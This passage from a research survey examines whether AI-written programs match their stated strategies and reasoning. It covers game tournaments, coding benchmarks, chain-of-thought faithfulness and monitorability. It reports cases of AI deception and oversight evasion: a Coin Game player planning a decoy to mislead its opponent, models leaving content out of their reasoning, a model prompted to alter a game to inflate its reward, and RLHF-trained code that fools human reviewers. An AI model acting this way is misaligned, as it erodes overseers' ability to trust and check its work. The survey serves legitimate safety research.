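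An appendix to the 2026 study prints six Public Goods programs, each the closest to the average fingerprint for its model and attitude. It doesn't print the original descriptions, but each program begins with a *docstring*, a short summary for human readers, in which the model also describes what the code should do.

The docstring of GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish program describes a strategy that defects by default, cooperates only after sustained majority cooperation, and has "cooldowns after low-cooperation rounds". The code includes a two-round cooldown, but it also has a rule missing from the docstring that makes the program defect for the rest of the game after two low-cooperation rounds in a row. If all the opponents defect in the first two rounds of a 20-round game and cooperate from then on, the program would cooperate in rounds 5 to 19 with only the cooldown, but with the extra rule it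 defects in all 20.

The difference between the docstring and the code resembles the difference between Tit for Two Tats and a strategy that never forgives. The model's original description may have included the permanent rule, in which case the code matches the description and the docstring is incomplete. Even then, anyone who approved the program from its docstring would have approved a more forgiving strategy than the one the code implements.

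In the docstring of Gemini's Collective program, the player defects if "the number of cooperators" falls below a threshold, which is two in a four-player game. One natural reading is that this number includes the player, but the code counts only the opponents. If the player and one opponent both cooperate in the first round, there are two cooperators, but the program counts one and defects. The two ways of counting lead to different moves after one of the four possible first-round results.

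Other docstrings are harder to test. The docstring for Claude's Collective program describes a "strong bias toward cooperation across all conditions", but the program defects three times out of four when no opponent has cooperated. Whether this contradicts the docstring depends on what counts as a bias, since a purely selfish player would defect every time. The docstring for Gemini's Selfish program describes it as reciprocating "when conditions favor it", which could be true of almost any code.

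GPT-5.4 Mini's Collective program matches its docstring but is needlessly complicated. It loops backwards through the history to count how many rounds in a row fell below a cooperation threshold, but then checks only whether the count is zero. That depends on the last round alone, so a single comparison would be enough.

### Complexity in repeated open-source games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied how programs change when models can read and respond to each other's code. Two copies of the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a strategy in words, coded it, and played a ten-round game. Each then received the other's program and the results so far, and wrote a new strategy and program. This went on for ten cycles, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times for each pairing. They gave the players one of three objectives: to maximise their score, to maximise it cooperatively, or to maximise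 it using deception where that helped.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cyclomatic complexity and Halstead effort fell over the cycles. The models first wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code, and later wrote simple rules based on the history of play, mostly variants of Tit for Tat. In the Coin Game, both measures rose until the last cycle, when they fell slightly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the rise to the need to reason about positions, coins and the opponent's movements.

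In a simulation where successful types of player spread, plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while cooperative and deceptive players could each persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper suggests, without testing it, that this happened because spatial strategies are harder to represent in programs. Rising complexity doesn't confirm that explanation, because the models may have been stating more elaborate strategies and coding them correctly. According to the paper, the games also differ in that strategies like Tit for Tat are common in training data, whereas the Coin Game requires new ones.

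The researchers gave GPT-4o the description and code of each program, along with the opponent's previous description and code, and had it classify the program as, for example, a countermeasure or an attempt at exploitation. One category, the feint, covered programs that seemed designed to mislead the opponent. Although GPT-4o received both the description and the code, it didn't score whether the code carried out the description.

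In a side experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both players had just cooperated. This doesn't establish that the programs detected similar code, because two programs that played Tit for Tat without comparing code would have cooperated throughout. The prompt included Tit for Tat as a recommended fallback, along with crude substitutes for a similarity check, such as trusting very short programs. Matches against programs with clearly different code would have been a better test.

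### A complete description and its program

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one full strategy description and its code, from a deceptive player in the Coin Game. A player earns one point for taking any coin, and the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour. The model, playing Blue, described a one-step look-ahead strategy in which it would predict Red's reply to each possible move and choose the move that gave Blue the largest net gain. To hide this from Red, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

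The program tries each move and simulates a reply, as described, but it differs from the description in several ways. The description gives three rules for breaking ties, starting with a preference for the blue coin, while the program has none and keeps the first of the best moves it finds. Taking the red coin should count as a net gain of three points, one for Blue and two lost by Red, but the program counts it as two. The error may rarely affect the choice, because the red coin still ranks above the blue one.

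The prediction of Red's reply contains a more serious error. According to the description, Red normally heads for the red coin. The program has a function for choosing Red's target, but it appears to pass the two coins to that function in the wrong order, so the simulated Red nearly always chases the blue coin. The description included a code sketch with the same call but didn't define the function. When the model wrote the function, it put the inputs in a different order, which made the call wrong.

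The program also has neither the decoy function nor the misleading comment that the model planned as a disguise. The prompt for the coding step forbade comments, so the model couldn't have included one without disobeying the prompt, but nothing prevented it from writing the decoy function.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chose this program because it was interesting, so it doesn't indicate how often such errors occur. It does show that a disagreement rate between the strategy and the code can be calculated even for a spatial game. The code assumes a three-by-three grid and ignores the history, so there are at most 9⁴, or 6,561, arrangements of two players and two coins to check. The main obstacle is the last tie-break, "minimising A's future opportunities" (A is Red), because someone would first have to decide how to measure an opportunity.

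### Readable code in rock-paper-scissors and poker

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, instead has the model write code directly, without a separate description, to build up a collection of programs. At each step, an algorithm computes the best mixture of the programs so far, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a new program to beat that mixture. The model either writes the program in one attempt, revises it after it loses, or works inside AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies the most successful programs.

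The researchers tested the final mixtures in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 human-written programs, most of them written for competitions, and in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, against three fixed opponents. The table gives each mixture's average result over all opponents and the size of its loss to the opponent that beat it by the most. For rock-paper-scissors, the row for revision after a loss uses the variant with the best balance between these two measures.

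| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Poker: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Revision after a loss | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The programs clearly beat the neural network in both games. In poker, the AlphaEvolve programs also had a better average score than a near-optimal equilibrium strategy, which scored 39.8, because they won more against the opponent that always calls.

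Hennes and colleagues describe the programs as interpretable, based on their own reading of the best program in each game. They didn't test whether other readers could predict the programs' moves or find mistakes in them, and both programs they print contain comments that don't match the code.

The rock-paper-scissors program is well commented and more than 300 lines long. It combines the votes of 32 predictors, one of which the docstring calls the "most critical expert". This predictor identifies which of five simpler methods has worked best and predicts the opponent's move as if the opponent were using that method too. One of the five methods stores its records under the name of a move, such as `'ROCK'`, but the predictor looks them up under `('ROCK',)`, which Python treats as a different key. Whenever that method has the best record, the lookup finds nothing and the predictor casts no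 vote. The program still runs on the other votes, and its average return of 238.3 would have placed it between second and third in the original competition.

In the poker program, the docstring describes a strategy that "collapses" into "a single, continuous 'bravery' parameter", which adapts to the opponent. The code has no such parameter. It counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises, and calculates the expected value of each move. The paper describes these calculations correctly, so its description was evidently based on the code. The docstring plausibly belongs to an earlier version of the program. The model edited the program in small pieces, as the prompt required, and an edit to the calculations wouldn't update the summary at the top.

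In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) also had models write programs directly, for two grid games. In one of them, Cleanup, apples grow only if some players spend time removing waste from a river. Gallego named the strategies after reading the finished code, for instance an "adaptive" schedule that assigns more cleaners as pollution rises. Because the names come from the code, they can't be used to check whether a program does what the model intended. The automatic checks covered syntax, unsafe operations and a trial run of 50 steps. Lin and colleagues likewise tested whether their programs ran correctly, without comparing the code with a stated strategy.

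Gallego's results give another reason not to judge a program by its score. In Cleanup, a program that assigns too few cleaners can earn the same reward as one that assigns too many, although they need opposite corrections. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received social measures such as equality and sustainability as well as the reward, the efficiency of its programs rose from 1.79 to 2.75. But the extra measures don't guarantee that a program plays the game as intended. When Gallego separately prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the set-up, it found ways to alter the game itself that multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the social measures.

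### Undelivered parcels in an auction tournament

Some of the clearest failures come from a logistics game. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025), models wrote programs that each run a delivery company. The companies bid for one parcel at a time, and the lowest bid wins. Each company must then plan routes for its two vehicles to deliver every parcel it won. GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 wrote 40 programs, which played against 17 that students and researchers had written before such models existed.

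During debugging, some of the models' programs failed to collect or deliver parcels they had won, although the prompt explicitly required it. Others overloaded their vehicles or ran past the time limit. Danassis attributes the missed deliveries to ignored instructions or errors in logic, but doesn't count either. In one example, the code took parcels off a full vehicle while revising the plan and never assigned them to another. This looks like a coding error, since no sensible strategy includes winning a parcel and never delivering it. In other cases, it's impossible to tell whether the strategy was bad or the code failed to implement it, because the models didn't have to state a strategy first.

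These failures don't appear in the tournament results. Danassis returned each error to the model that had made it, sometimes 5 to 15 times, and started over if the model couldn't fix it. The 40 model-written programs in the tournament are those that remained from a considerably larger number. Even so, students' programs took the top five places, and 33 of the 40 ranked below a simple baseline that makes the same bid for every parcel. All four models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to what current models can do.

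In preliminary trials on simpler delivery problems, the prompt specified A*, a standard search algorithm. A* is guaranteed to find an optimal plan only if it never overestimates the distance to the goal. Three of the four models at first wrote estimates that could be too high, despite repeated instructions in the prompt. In another trial, a model produced an inefficient program and offered to improve it by "supporting multiple pickups before delivery". The model described its program accurately and had knowingly delivered less than the prompt required.

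In one part of the tournament, GPT-5 read each model's program and wrote a list of improvements, which the original model then implemented. Gemini's two programs written with this advice won 8% and 6% of their matches, while its two programs written from the same starting prompt without the advice won 57% and 61%. The advice may have been bad, or Gemini may have implemented good advice badly. Comparing the list of improvements with the new code would help show which happened, but the paper reports only the match results.

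## Programming experiments that compare a model's reasoning with its code

Ordinary programming tasks come with tests, so researchers can judge a model's reasoning and separately check whether its code works. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code. The stated strategy here is the model's chain of thought, which is often looser than the strategies models write for games.

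### Correct reasoning with failing code, and the reverse

The pairs came from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each model attempted 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark built from open-source projects, and 111 feature requests from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues. The code passed its tests in 210 cases and failed in 813.

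Four experts, each with more than ten years of programming experience, examined 262 of the failing cases and agreed on a list of flaws in the reasoning. Three graduate students and an undergraduate then labelled the other 551, two people to each case. The researchers also judged the reasoning behind the 210 passing programs. Their counts give this table:

| | Reasoning correct | Reasoning flawed | Total |
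|---|---|---|---|
| Code passed | 185 | 25 | 210 |
| Code failed | 56 | 757 | 813 |
| Total | 241 | 782 | 1,023 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the reasoning was flawed in 11.9% (25 of 210) of the cases with correct code, and that the code was wrong in 18.5% of the cases with correct reasoning. The second percentage should be out of 241 cases, but 56 of 241 is 23.2%, and they don't explain the difference.

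The overall rate also combines very different results from the benchmarks. After correct reasoning, the code failed in 12 of 182 cases on CoderEval (7%) and in 44 of 59 on SWE-bench (75%). A CoderEval task requires one function, while a new feature in SWE-bench can require coordinated changes to several files, so there are many more ways for the code to be wrong even when the outline is sound.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to models not following their own steps. Their labels can't show this, because "wrong code" means code that failed a test, and nobody recorded whether it departed from the reasoning. Some of the 56 programs may have followed reasoning that was correct but too general to determine the code's details. Some of the 757 programs that failed after flawed reasoning may also have departed from that reasoning. So neither 18.5% nor 23.2% is the rate at which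 code departed from the reasoning.

The labels may also depend on the test results. The experts could see the reference solution and the error messages, and the researchers assumed from the start that failing code goes with poor reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, the labels match the tests perfectly: all 70 passing programs have correct reasoning and all 160 failing ones have flawed reasoning. For the other two models, there are 37 mismatches on the same tasks. A perfect match would be surprising if the experts had judged the reasoning without knowing the test results.

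The paper contains no worked example of either mismatch, but one of its cases comes close to the first. The task was to remove the trailing path separator, such as a slash, from each string in a list. In its reasoning, the model planned to remove "the trailing OS separator", which most naturally means one separator, but its code called `item.rstrip(os.sep)`, which removes every separator at the end. Zhang and colleagues classify this as an unclear request because the prompt didn't mention repeated separators.

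Another of their cases shows how flawed reasoning could still lead to working code. A model had to write a configuration file and create any missing directories first, but its reasoning left out the directories. If the code had still included the usual line for creating them, it could have passed. Anyone who read only the reasoning would then have been wrong about what the program did.

Some of the 25 passing programs with flawed reasoning may have no gap between reasoning and code, because the researchers count redundant steps as a flaw, and a program can carry out a redundant step faithfully and still pass. In the reasoning for failing code, 53.6% of the problems came from the prompt. One prompt asked for a check on an optimisation module without naming the module, so the models put a placeholder in the code.

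### A constraint that loses to a habit

A model can take account of a constraint in one line of code and lose it in the next. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IntentCoding*, traced a case of this to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, the small pieces of text it writes one at a time. They asked DeepSeek-Coder for a function that decides whether a number *n* is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The program begins by rejecting odd values of *n*, so the word "even" had some effect. It then searches for the four numbers with nested loops that begin like this:

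`for i in range(1, n):`

These loops try odd numbers as well as even ones. The resulting program is wrong for only two inputs, 4 (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) and 6 (1 + 1 + 1 + 3), which it accepts although the prompt gives both as examples to reject. Starting all four loops at 2 would correct the program. The loops would still try odd numbers, but the smallest possible sum would be 8, and every even number from 8 upwards is a sum of four positive even numbers.

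To measure the effect of the request, the researchers ran the model with and without access to it and compared the scores for the first number in `range`:

| Next token | Request hidden | Request visible | Corrected, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.395 |
| 2 (right) | 0.242 | 0.359 | 0.476 |

The request raised the score of the right token and slightly lowered the score of the wrong one, 1. But 1 still had the highest score, so a model that always writes the highest-scoring token will write 1. Loops that start at 1 are common, which may be why the model prefers 1 when it can't see the request.

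The proposed correction exaggerates the effect of the request. At each step, it adds a multiple of the difference between the two scores:

corrected score = visible score + α × (visible score − hidden score)

Setting α to 1 gives the last column of the table, where the top token is 2. The top token changes from 1 to 2 at an α of about 0.37. Because a good value can't be known in advance, the method tries six, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In this example, the top token is 1 at the two lowest values and 2 at the other four, so both become candidates. Beam search, which develops several partial programs side by side, then chooses between the programs that follow from them.

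Fang and colleagues also built a benchmark of short tasks that combine simple constraints on the type, number and size of the values a function returns. DeepSeek-Coder met every constraint in 93% of tasks with two constraints but in only 23% of tasks with four. If the model met each of two pairs of constraints independently 93% of the time, it would meet all four in 86% of tasks. Either some constraints are harder than others or the constraints interfere with each other.

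On the four-constraint tasks, the correction raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 23% to 39%, CodeLlama's from 31% to 53% and Qwen2.5-Coder's from 46% to 65%. Beam search alone raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy to 28%. On HumanEval, a general programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder did better with plain beam search (70.1%) than with the correction (65.2%).

Fang and colleagues used small models and hid the user's request rather than a strategy the model had written. The same weakness could affect a written strategy, since a model also reads its own plan as text and has to give it enough weight at every token. Hiding the plan instead would test this directly, but they didn't try it.

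### Debugging the strategy before the code

If a strategy is wrong, code that follows it faithfully will be wrong too, so it may help to correct the strategy first. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planning problems such as moving packages between cities by truck and plane. For each type of problem, the model had to write one Python program that could solve every instance.

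In an earlier method by Silver and colleagues, the model described a strategy and then went straight to the code. Stein and colleagues had it write pseudocode, a list of steps in ordinary language with programming words such as "for each" and "if". Pseudocode can't run, so they checked it indirectly:

1. A model follows the pseudocode to produce a plan for a small problem.
2. A conventional program checks whether every action in the plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.
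3. If the plan fails, the model identifies the step responsible and revises the pseudocode.
4. After at most five revisions, the version that solved the most problems goes on to the coding stage.

In one case, the pseudocode had the program load a package onto a plane while the package was still in a truck. The plan failed, and the model added the missing unloading step. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that a good strategy can also fail the check, because the model may follow it badly.

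They also changed the coding stage. When a program failed, the model had to explain the error before revising the code, and if the revisions didn't work, it could write a new program from the same pseudocode. On 17 types of problem, the full method solved between 12 and 23 percentage points more instances than the better of two baselines, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best average, at 82%.

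To find out which changes mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time for three models. The table gives the average percentage of instances solved:

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60 | 48 | 64 |
| No debugging of the strategy | 49 | 50 | 59 |
| No explanation of code errors | 48 | 42 | 54 |
| No fresh starts on the program | 40 | 45 | 65 |

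Debugging the strategy raised GPT-4o's score by 11 points and Qwen's by 5, but Llama scored 2 points higher without it. Each type of problem had only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

GPT-4o gained the most from fresh starts, which raised its average from 40% to 60%. Each new program started from the same pseudocode, so many of the failures without fresh starts probably arose in the coding stage. However, some of the new programs may instead have succeeded by departing from a faulty strategy.

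Errors remained in many of the final programs. Across the four models, 35–51% of the recorded errors were actions that broke the problem's rules, 24–32% were plans that didn't reach the goal, 13–23% were crashes, and 12–15% were programs that ran out of time. Only the crashes clearly came from translating the strategy into Python. One program crashed when it tried to delete the record of a truck at a location where it no longer had the truck recorded. A strategy in words doesn't require such records, so writing the code can introduce new errors. A forbidden action or a missed goal could come from either the strategy or the code, and Stein and colleagues didn't separate the two.

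The researchers read the programs that solved every test instance and confirmed that these would solve any instance their problem generators could produce. Some still relied on features of the generators. In a newspaper-delivery problem, two of GPT-4o's three programs assumed that the deliverer starts at the home base. In a problem about lifts, its programs used a floor's name to work out which building it belonged to. If the pseudocode didn't mention these assumptions, the code differs from it in a way that no generated test would expose.

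### Requirements the user never stated

*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) reports a different kind of failure. The researchers took 49 problems from an existing benchmark, removed one or more requirements from each prompt, and turned the removed requirements into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem from the shortened prompt and one visible test. About 94% of Claude's solutions and 93% of GPT-4.1's passed the visible test. Of the solutions that passed, an average of 54.5% per problem for Claude and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 failed at least one hidden test. These averages cover only the problems with at least one solution that passed the visible test, which were 47 for Claude and 46 for GPT-4.1.

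In one DevIntent problem, the prompt asked for the unique elements of a list, and a hidden test required them in ascending order. Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. If the model's strategy was to keep the first copy of each element in its original position, a program that followed it exactly would still fail, because DevIntent measures the gap between the request and the program.

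The failures were also very consistent within each problem. For 45 of Claude's 47 problems and 42 of GPT-4.1's 46, either all the solutions that passed the visible test failed a hidden test or none did. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model's usual approach happens to satisfy the missing requirement. When the researchers removed the same ascending-order requirement from a problem about prime factors, all the solutions passed, because the standard method finds the factors in that order.

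Some of the hidden requirements were impossible to guess. One problem asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case, but a hidden test also required it to reverse any string without letters. One person decided what each user had "intended", and removing different requirements would change the rates. The rates can't be added to or compared with the mismatches in Zhang and colleagues' study.

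### Does the reasoning determine the code?

The 25 programs that passed after flawed reasoning cast some doubt on whether written reasoning reflects what a model intends. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models used their general knowledge to correct flawed steps while writing the code. If so, the written reasoning didn't fully determine the program. Weak tests could also explain some of these cases, since a program that follows a flawed step may pass if no test depends on that step.

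The researchers also had each model repair its flawed reasoning and write new code from it. None of the original programs had passed, and even with a detailed description of the error, at most 7.4% of the new ones passed on CoderEval and 2.8% on SWE-bench. Either the repairs were poor or the reasoning wasn't the main obstacle. The models were poor at recognising flaws. DeepSeek-R1 found only 9% of the flawed reasoning on CoderEval by itself, and 43% in a debate where a second model challenged the reasoning and a third gave a verdict.

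Outside programming, experts have tried to judge whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labeled 1,183 answers to questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. Of the 790 correct answers, 185 (23%) came with reasoning that the annotators considered unfaithful, for example because it skipped steps or justified an answer already chosen. Another 189 answers were wrong but came with reasoning they considered faithful. The annotators saw only the text, so they could identify signs of unfaithfulness but could not observe the model's computation.

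*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and finds cases where the written reasoning doesn't reveal what drives the answer. The experiments interfere with the reasoning to establish how far the model depends on it, and such cases occur at all three levels of dependence. This challenges the argument that written reasoning should be reliable on hard problems because the model needs it to reach the answer and can't simply add it afterwards. A program could likewise depend on its written plan and also on something the plan leaves out.

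Training can weaken the link further. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines an earlier method, CodeReasoner, that trains models to predict what a program will return. The method rewards a correct final answer in the right format and ignores the intermediate steps. A model that loses track of a variable but guesses the right result gets the same reward as one that follows every step correctly, so the reward does not discourage reasoning that fails to match the program.

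Different training may strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its code. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages the written reasoning to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. On three benchmarks, the method made the model's safety-related behaviour easier to predict from its reasoning. This is promising for code audits, but predicting whether a model will behave safely is easier than predicting each branch of a program.

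None of these 2026 studies repeats Zhang and colleagues' labelling on current models. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) comes closer because it relates the behaviour of reasoning traces to code correctness in code generation and bug fixing, but it isn't a replication. The 11.9% and 23.2% figures describe models from around the start of 2025, the best of which passed only 30% of the CoderEval tasks. These figures could be much too high or too low for current models.

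### Solving problems without visible reasoning

Newer models may also show less reasoning to compare with their code. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) raises the possibility that larger models internalise reasoning patterns that smaller ones have to write out. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

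The institute measured this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests didn't measure how often models leave content out without being asked.

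Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without written steps as initial training improves their text prediction. Some changes in model design have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, although they describe their measures as imperfect.

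These results come from mathematics problems solved without written reasoning, so they don't show how much planning current models leave out when they code. If the trend extends to programming, a model could work out a whole program without writing down a strategy. A developer could still ask for a description and measure how often the program departs from it, but a low rate would show only that the description was accurate. The model could have chosen the program for reasons it never wrote down.

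## Experiments on reading and auditing dense code

To compare a program with its stated strategy, a reader first has to work out what the program does. In 2025, one of the better language models could predict one simple fact about a game-playing program from its code about 88% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, students who had ten minutes per program misjudged nearly half of the programs written by a model whose training had rewarded passing two easy tests.

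### Predicting cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), a benchmark to measure whether models can predict a strategy's behaviour by reading its code. It contains 239 programs from the Axelrod library, each between 23 and 278 lines long. The model receives one program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds if its opponent does. The researchers determined the correct answers by running every program against an opponent that always cooperates.

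A program's name can give the answer away, since a model that has read about game theory knows how Tit for Tat plays. The researchers therefore made two altered versions of each program. The *masked* version has no comments or docstrings, and a meaningless label replaces the name of the strategy. In the *obfuscated* version, random strings also replace the names of functions, variables and parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the twelve models:

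| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1, immediate answer | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1, written reasoning first | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, written reasoning first | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |
| Mistral Small, written reasoning first | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

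The percentages fit a set of 241 programs better than one of 239. Assuming 241, o4-mini misjudged 30 of the original programs, 29 of the masked ones and 38 of the obfuscated ones.

Obfuscating the code had only a minor effect on the strongest models, but the weaker ones depended more on names. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who call the effect minor overall, asked ten models to write out their reasoning. Average accuracy across those models fell from 82.5% on the original code to 76.3% on the obfuscated code, and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points.

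Written reasoning made a much larger difference than names did, raising Mistral Small's score on the original programs from 40% to 80%. A score of 40% is below chance on a yes-or-no question, which suggests that the model was giving most programs the same answer without analysing them.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones very likely score higher. But a higher score would still be hard to interpret because of how the benchmark works.

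### The share of cooperative programs

The SPARC paper doesn't report what share of the programs cooperate, so the 88% accuracy is hard to interpret. If 80% of them cooperate, a model could score 80% by always answering "yes".

Axelrod-Python, the project behind the library, has published tournament results that give a partial answer. They cover about 240 library strategies and a few variants, and record how often each strategy opened with cooperation and how often it cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. If both figures are 100%, the strategy must always cooperate with a constant cooperator, because every round ends in mutual cooperation. At least 57 of the library strategies meet this condition. A model that always answered "no" would therefore score at most about 76%, and o4-mini scored at least 11 points higher.

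The true share of cooperative programs is higher than this count. OmegaTFT, the strategy with a counter for detecting random play, misses the condition because it cooperated after only 99.97% of mutually cooperative rounds in the tournament. But against a constant cooperator its counter would never rise, so it would always cooperate. Many other strategies may also stop cooperating only with particular opponents. The tournament figures don't show how many, so they give no useful upper limit on the score a model could get by always answering "yes".

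Reporting accuracy separately for cooperative and uncooperative programs would solve this problem. It would also be more useful to an auditor, who loses some time by wrongly rejecting a cooperative program but deploys an uncooperative one by wrongly approving it.

### Programs that use randomness

Of the 239 programs, 85 make random choices. The models were significantly less accurate on these than on the 154 deterministic ones. Randomness makes programs harder to predict, but some of the difference may come from how the researchers determined the right answers.

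They labelled a program cooperative if it cooperated in all ten rounds when they ran it, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. One library strategy, Arrogant QLearner, opened with cooperation 95% of the time in the Axelrod-Python results and cooperated after about 95% of mutually cooperative rounds. If it behaved like that towards an opponent that always cooperated, it would cooperate in all ten rounds, and so be labelled cooperative, in about 60% of single runs (0.95¹⁰). A model that understood the code perfectly and answered "no" because the program might defect would then be marked wrong about 60% of the time.

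Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could have avoided this by asking for a probability of cooperation and comparing it with the rate over many runs. That comparison would also be better suited to auditing a stated strategy with a random element, such as forgiving a defection one time in three.

### What the benchmark leaves out

SPARC's question covers a tiny part of each program's behaviour. Of the 1,023 opponent histories in a ten-round game, only ten arise against a constant cooperator: the empty history before the first round and the nine containing only cooperation. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model understands how a program responds to a defection.

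The correct and faulty versions of Tit for Two Tats both cooperate in every round against an opponent that always cooperates, so the right answer for both is "yes". A model could score 100% on SPARC without noticing that kind of error.

Renaming is also a weak test of dense logic, because the obfuscated program has the same branches, loops and conditions as the original. Its cyclomatic complexity is therefore identical, and its Halstead effort hardly changes, since the spelling of names doesn't affect it.

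The single line of code that chooses moves from a 256-digit table shows the difference between obscure names and dense logic. Giving `TABLE` and `index` random names would make the line only slightly harder to understand, because the digits determine its behaviour. Replacing an ordinary program with an equivalent table would be a far more direct test of how well readers understand dense logic than renaming its variables.

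Models may also recognise some obfuscated programs from their structure. The Axelrod library has been public for years, and its code was probably in their training data. About 2% of the programs also kept traces of their original names after obfuscation. To separate recognition from analysis, a researcher could change one condition in a well-known strategy and check whether the model's prediction changes with it. The two Tit for Two Tats lines could serve as the original and changed versions, provided the question includes opponents that mix their moves.

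### Students checking model-written programs

SPARC had no human readers. The main experiment with human readers is in an older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers suspected that it could teach a model to produce wrong answers that look right.

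The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model, to imitate reference solutions to competition-style programming problems, then trained it further with a reward. They had too few human ratings of programs to learn from, so they based the reward on how their reviewers had worked in a pilot. Those reviewers had usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, even if it failed the rest. The problems have 34 tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

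This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a human reviewer's judgement, close to the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. True correctness had a lower correlation with the reviewers' judgements, at 0.49.

Ten computing and electronics students with Python experience then judged programs for 250 problems, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after the rewarded training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A confident judgement earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

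| | Before rewarded training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The students' acceptance rate rose by 14 percentage points after the model was trained, though its programs were barely more likely to be correct. The figures for incorrect programs cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be due to the trained model failing on different problems. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes with the trained model's programs. The researchers found a similar effect when other reviewers judged a model's answers to questions about long texts.

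The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the result. But they used about nine of the ten minutes they had for each program. They might have caught more of the errors with an hour, though we can't tell from this experiment how many more.

### Why the errors were harder to catch

The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. According to Wen and colleagues, the students found these programs hard to follow and relied on tests instead. The original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the student's tests.

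In one problem, the original model put its main check in a separate function, where reviewers could easily find its mistake. The trained model's solution had no helper functions and relied on nested loops and conditions. It passed 27% of the problem's official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the reviewers wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

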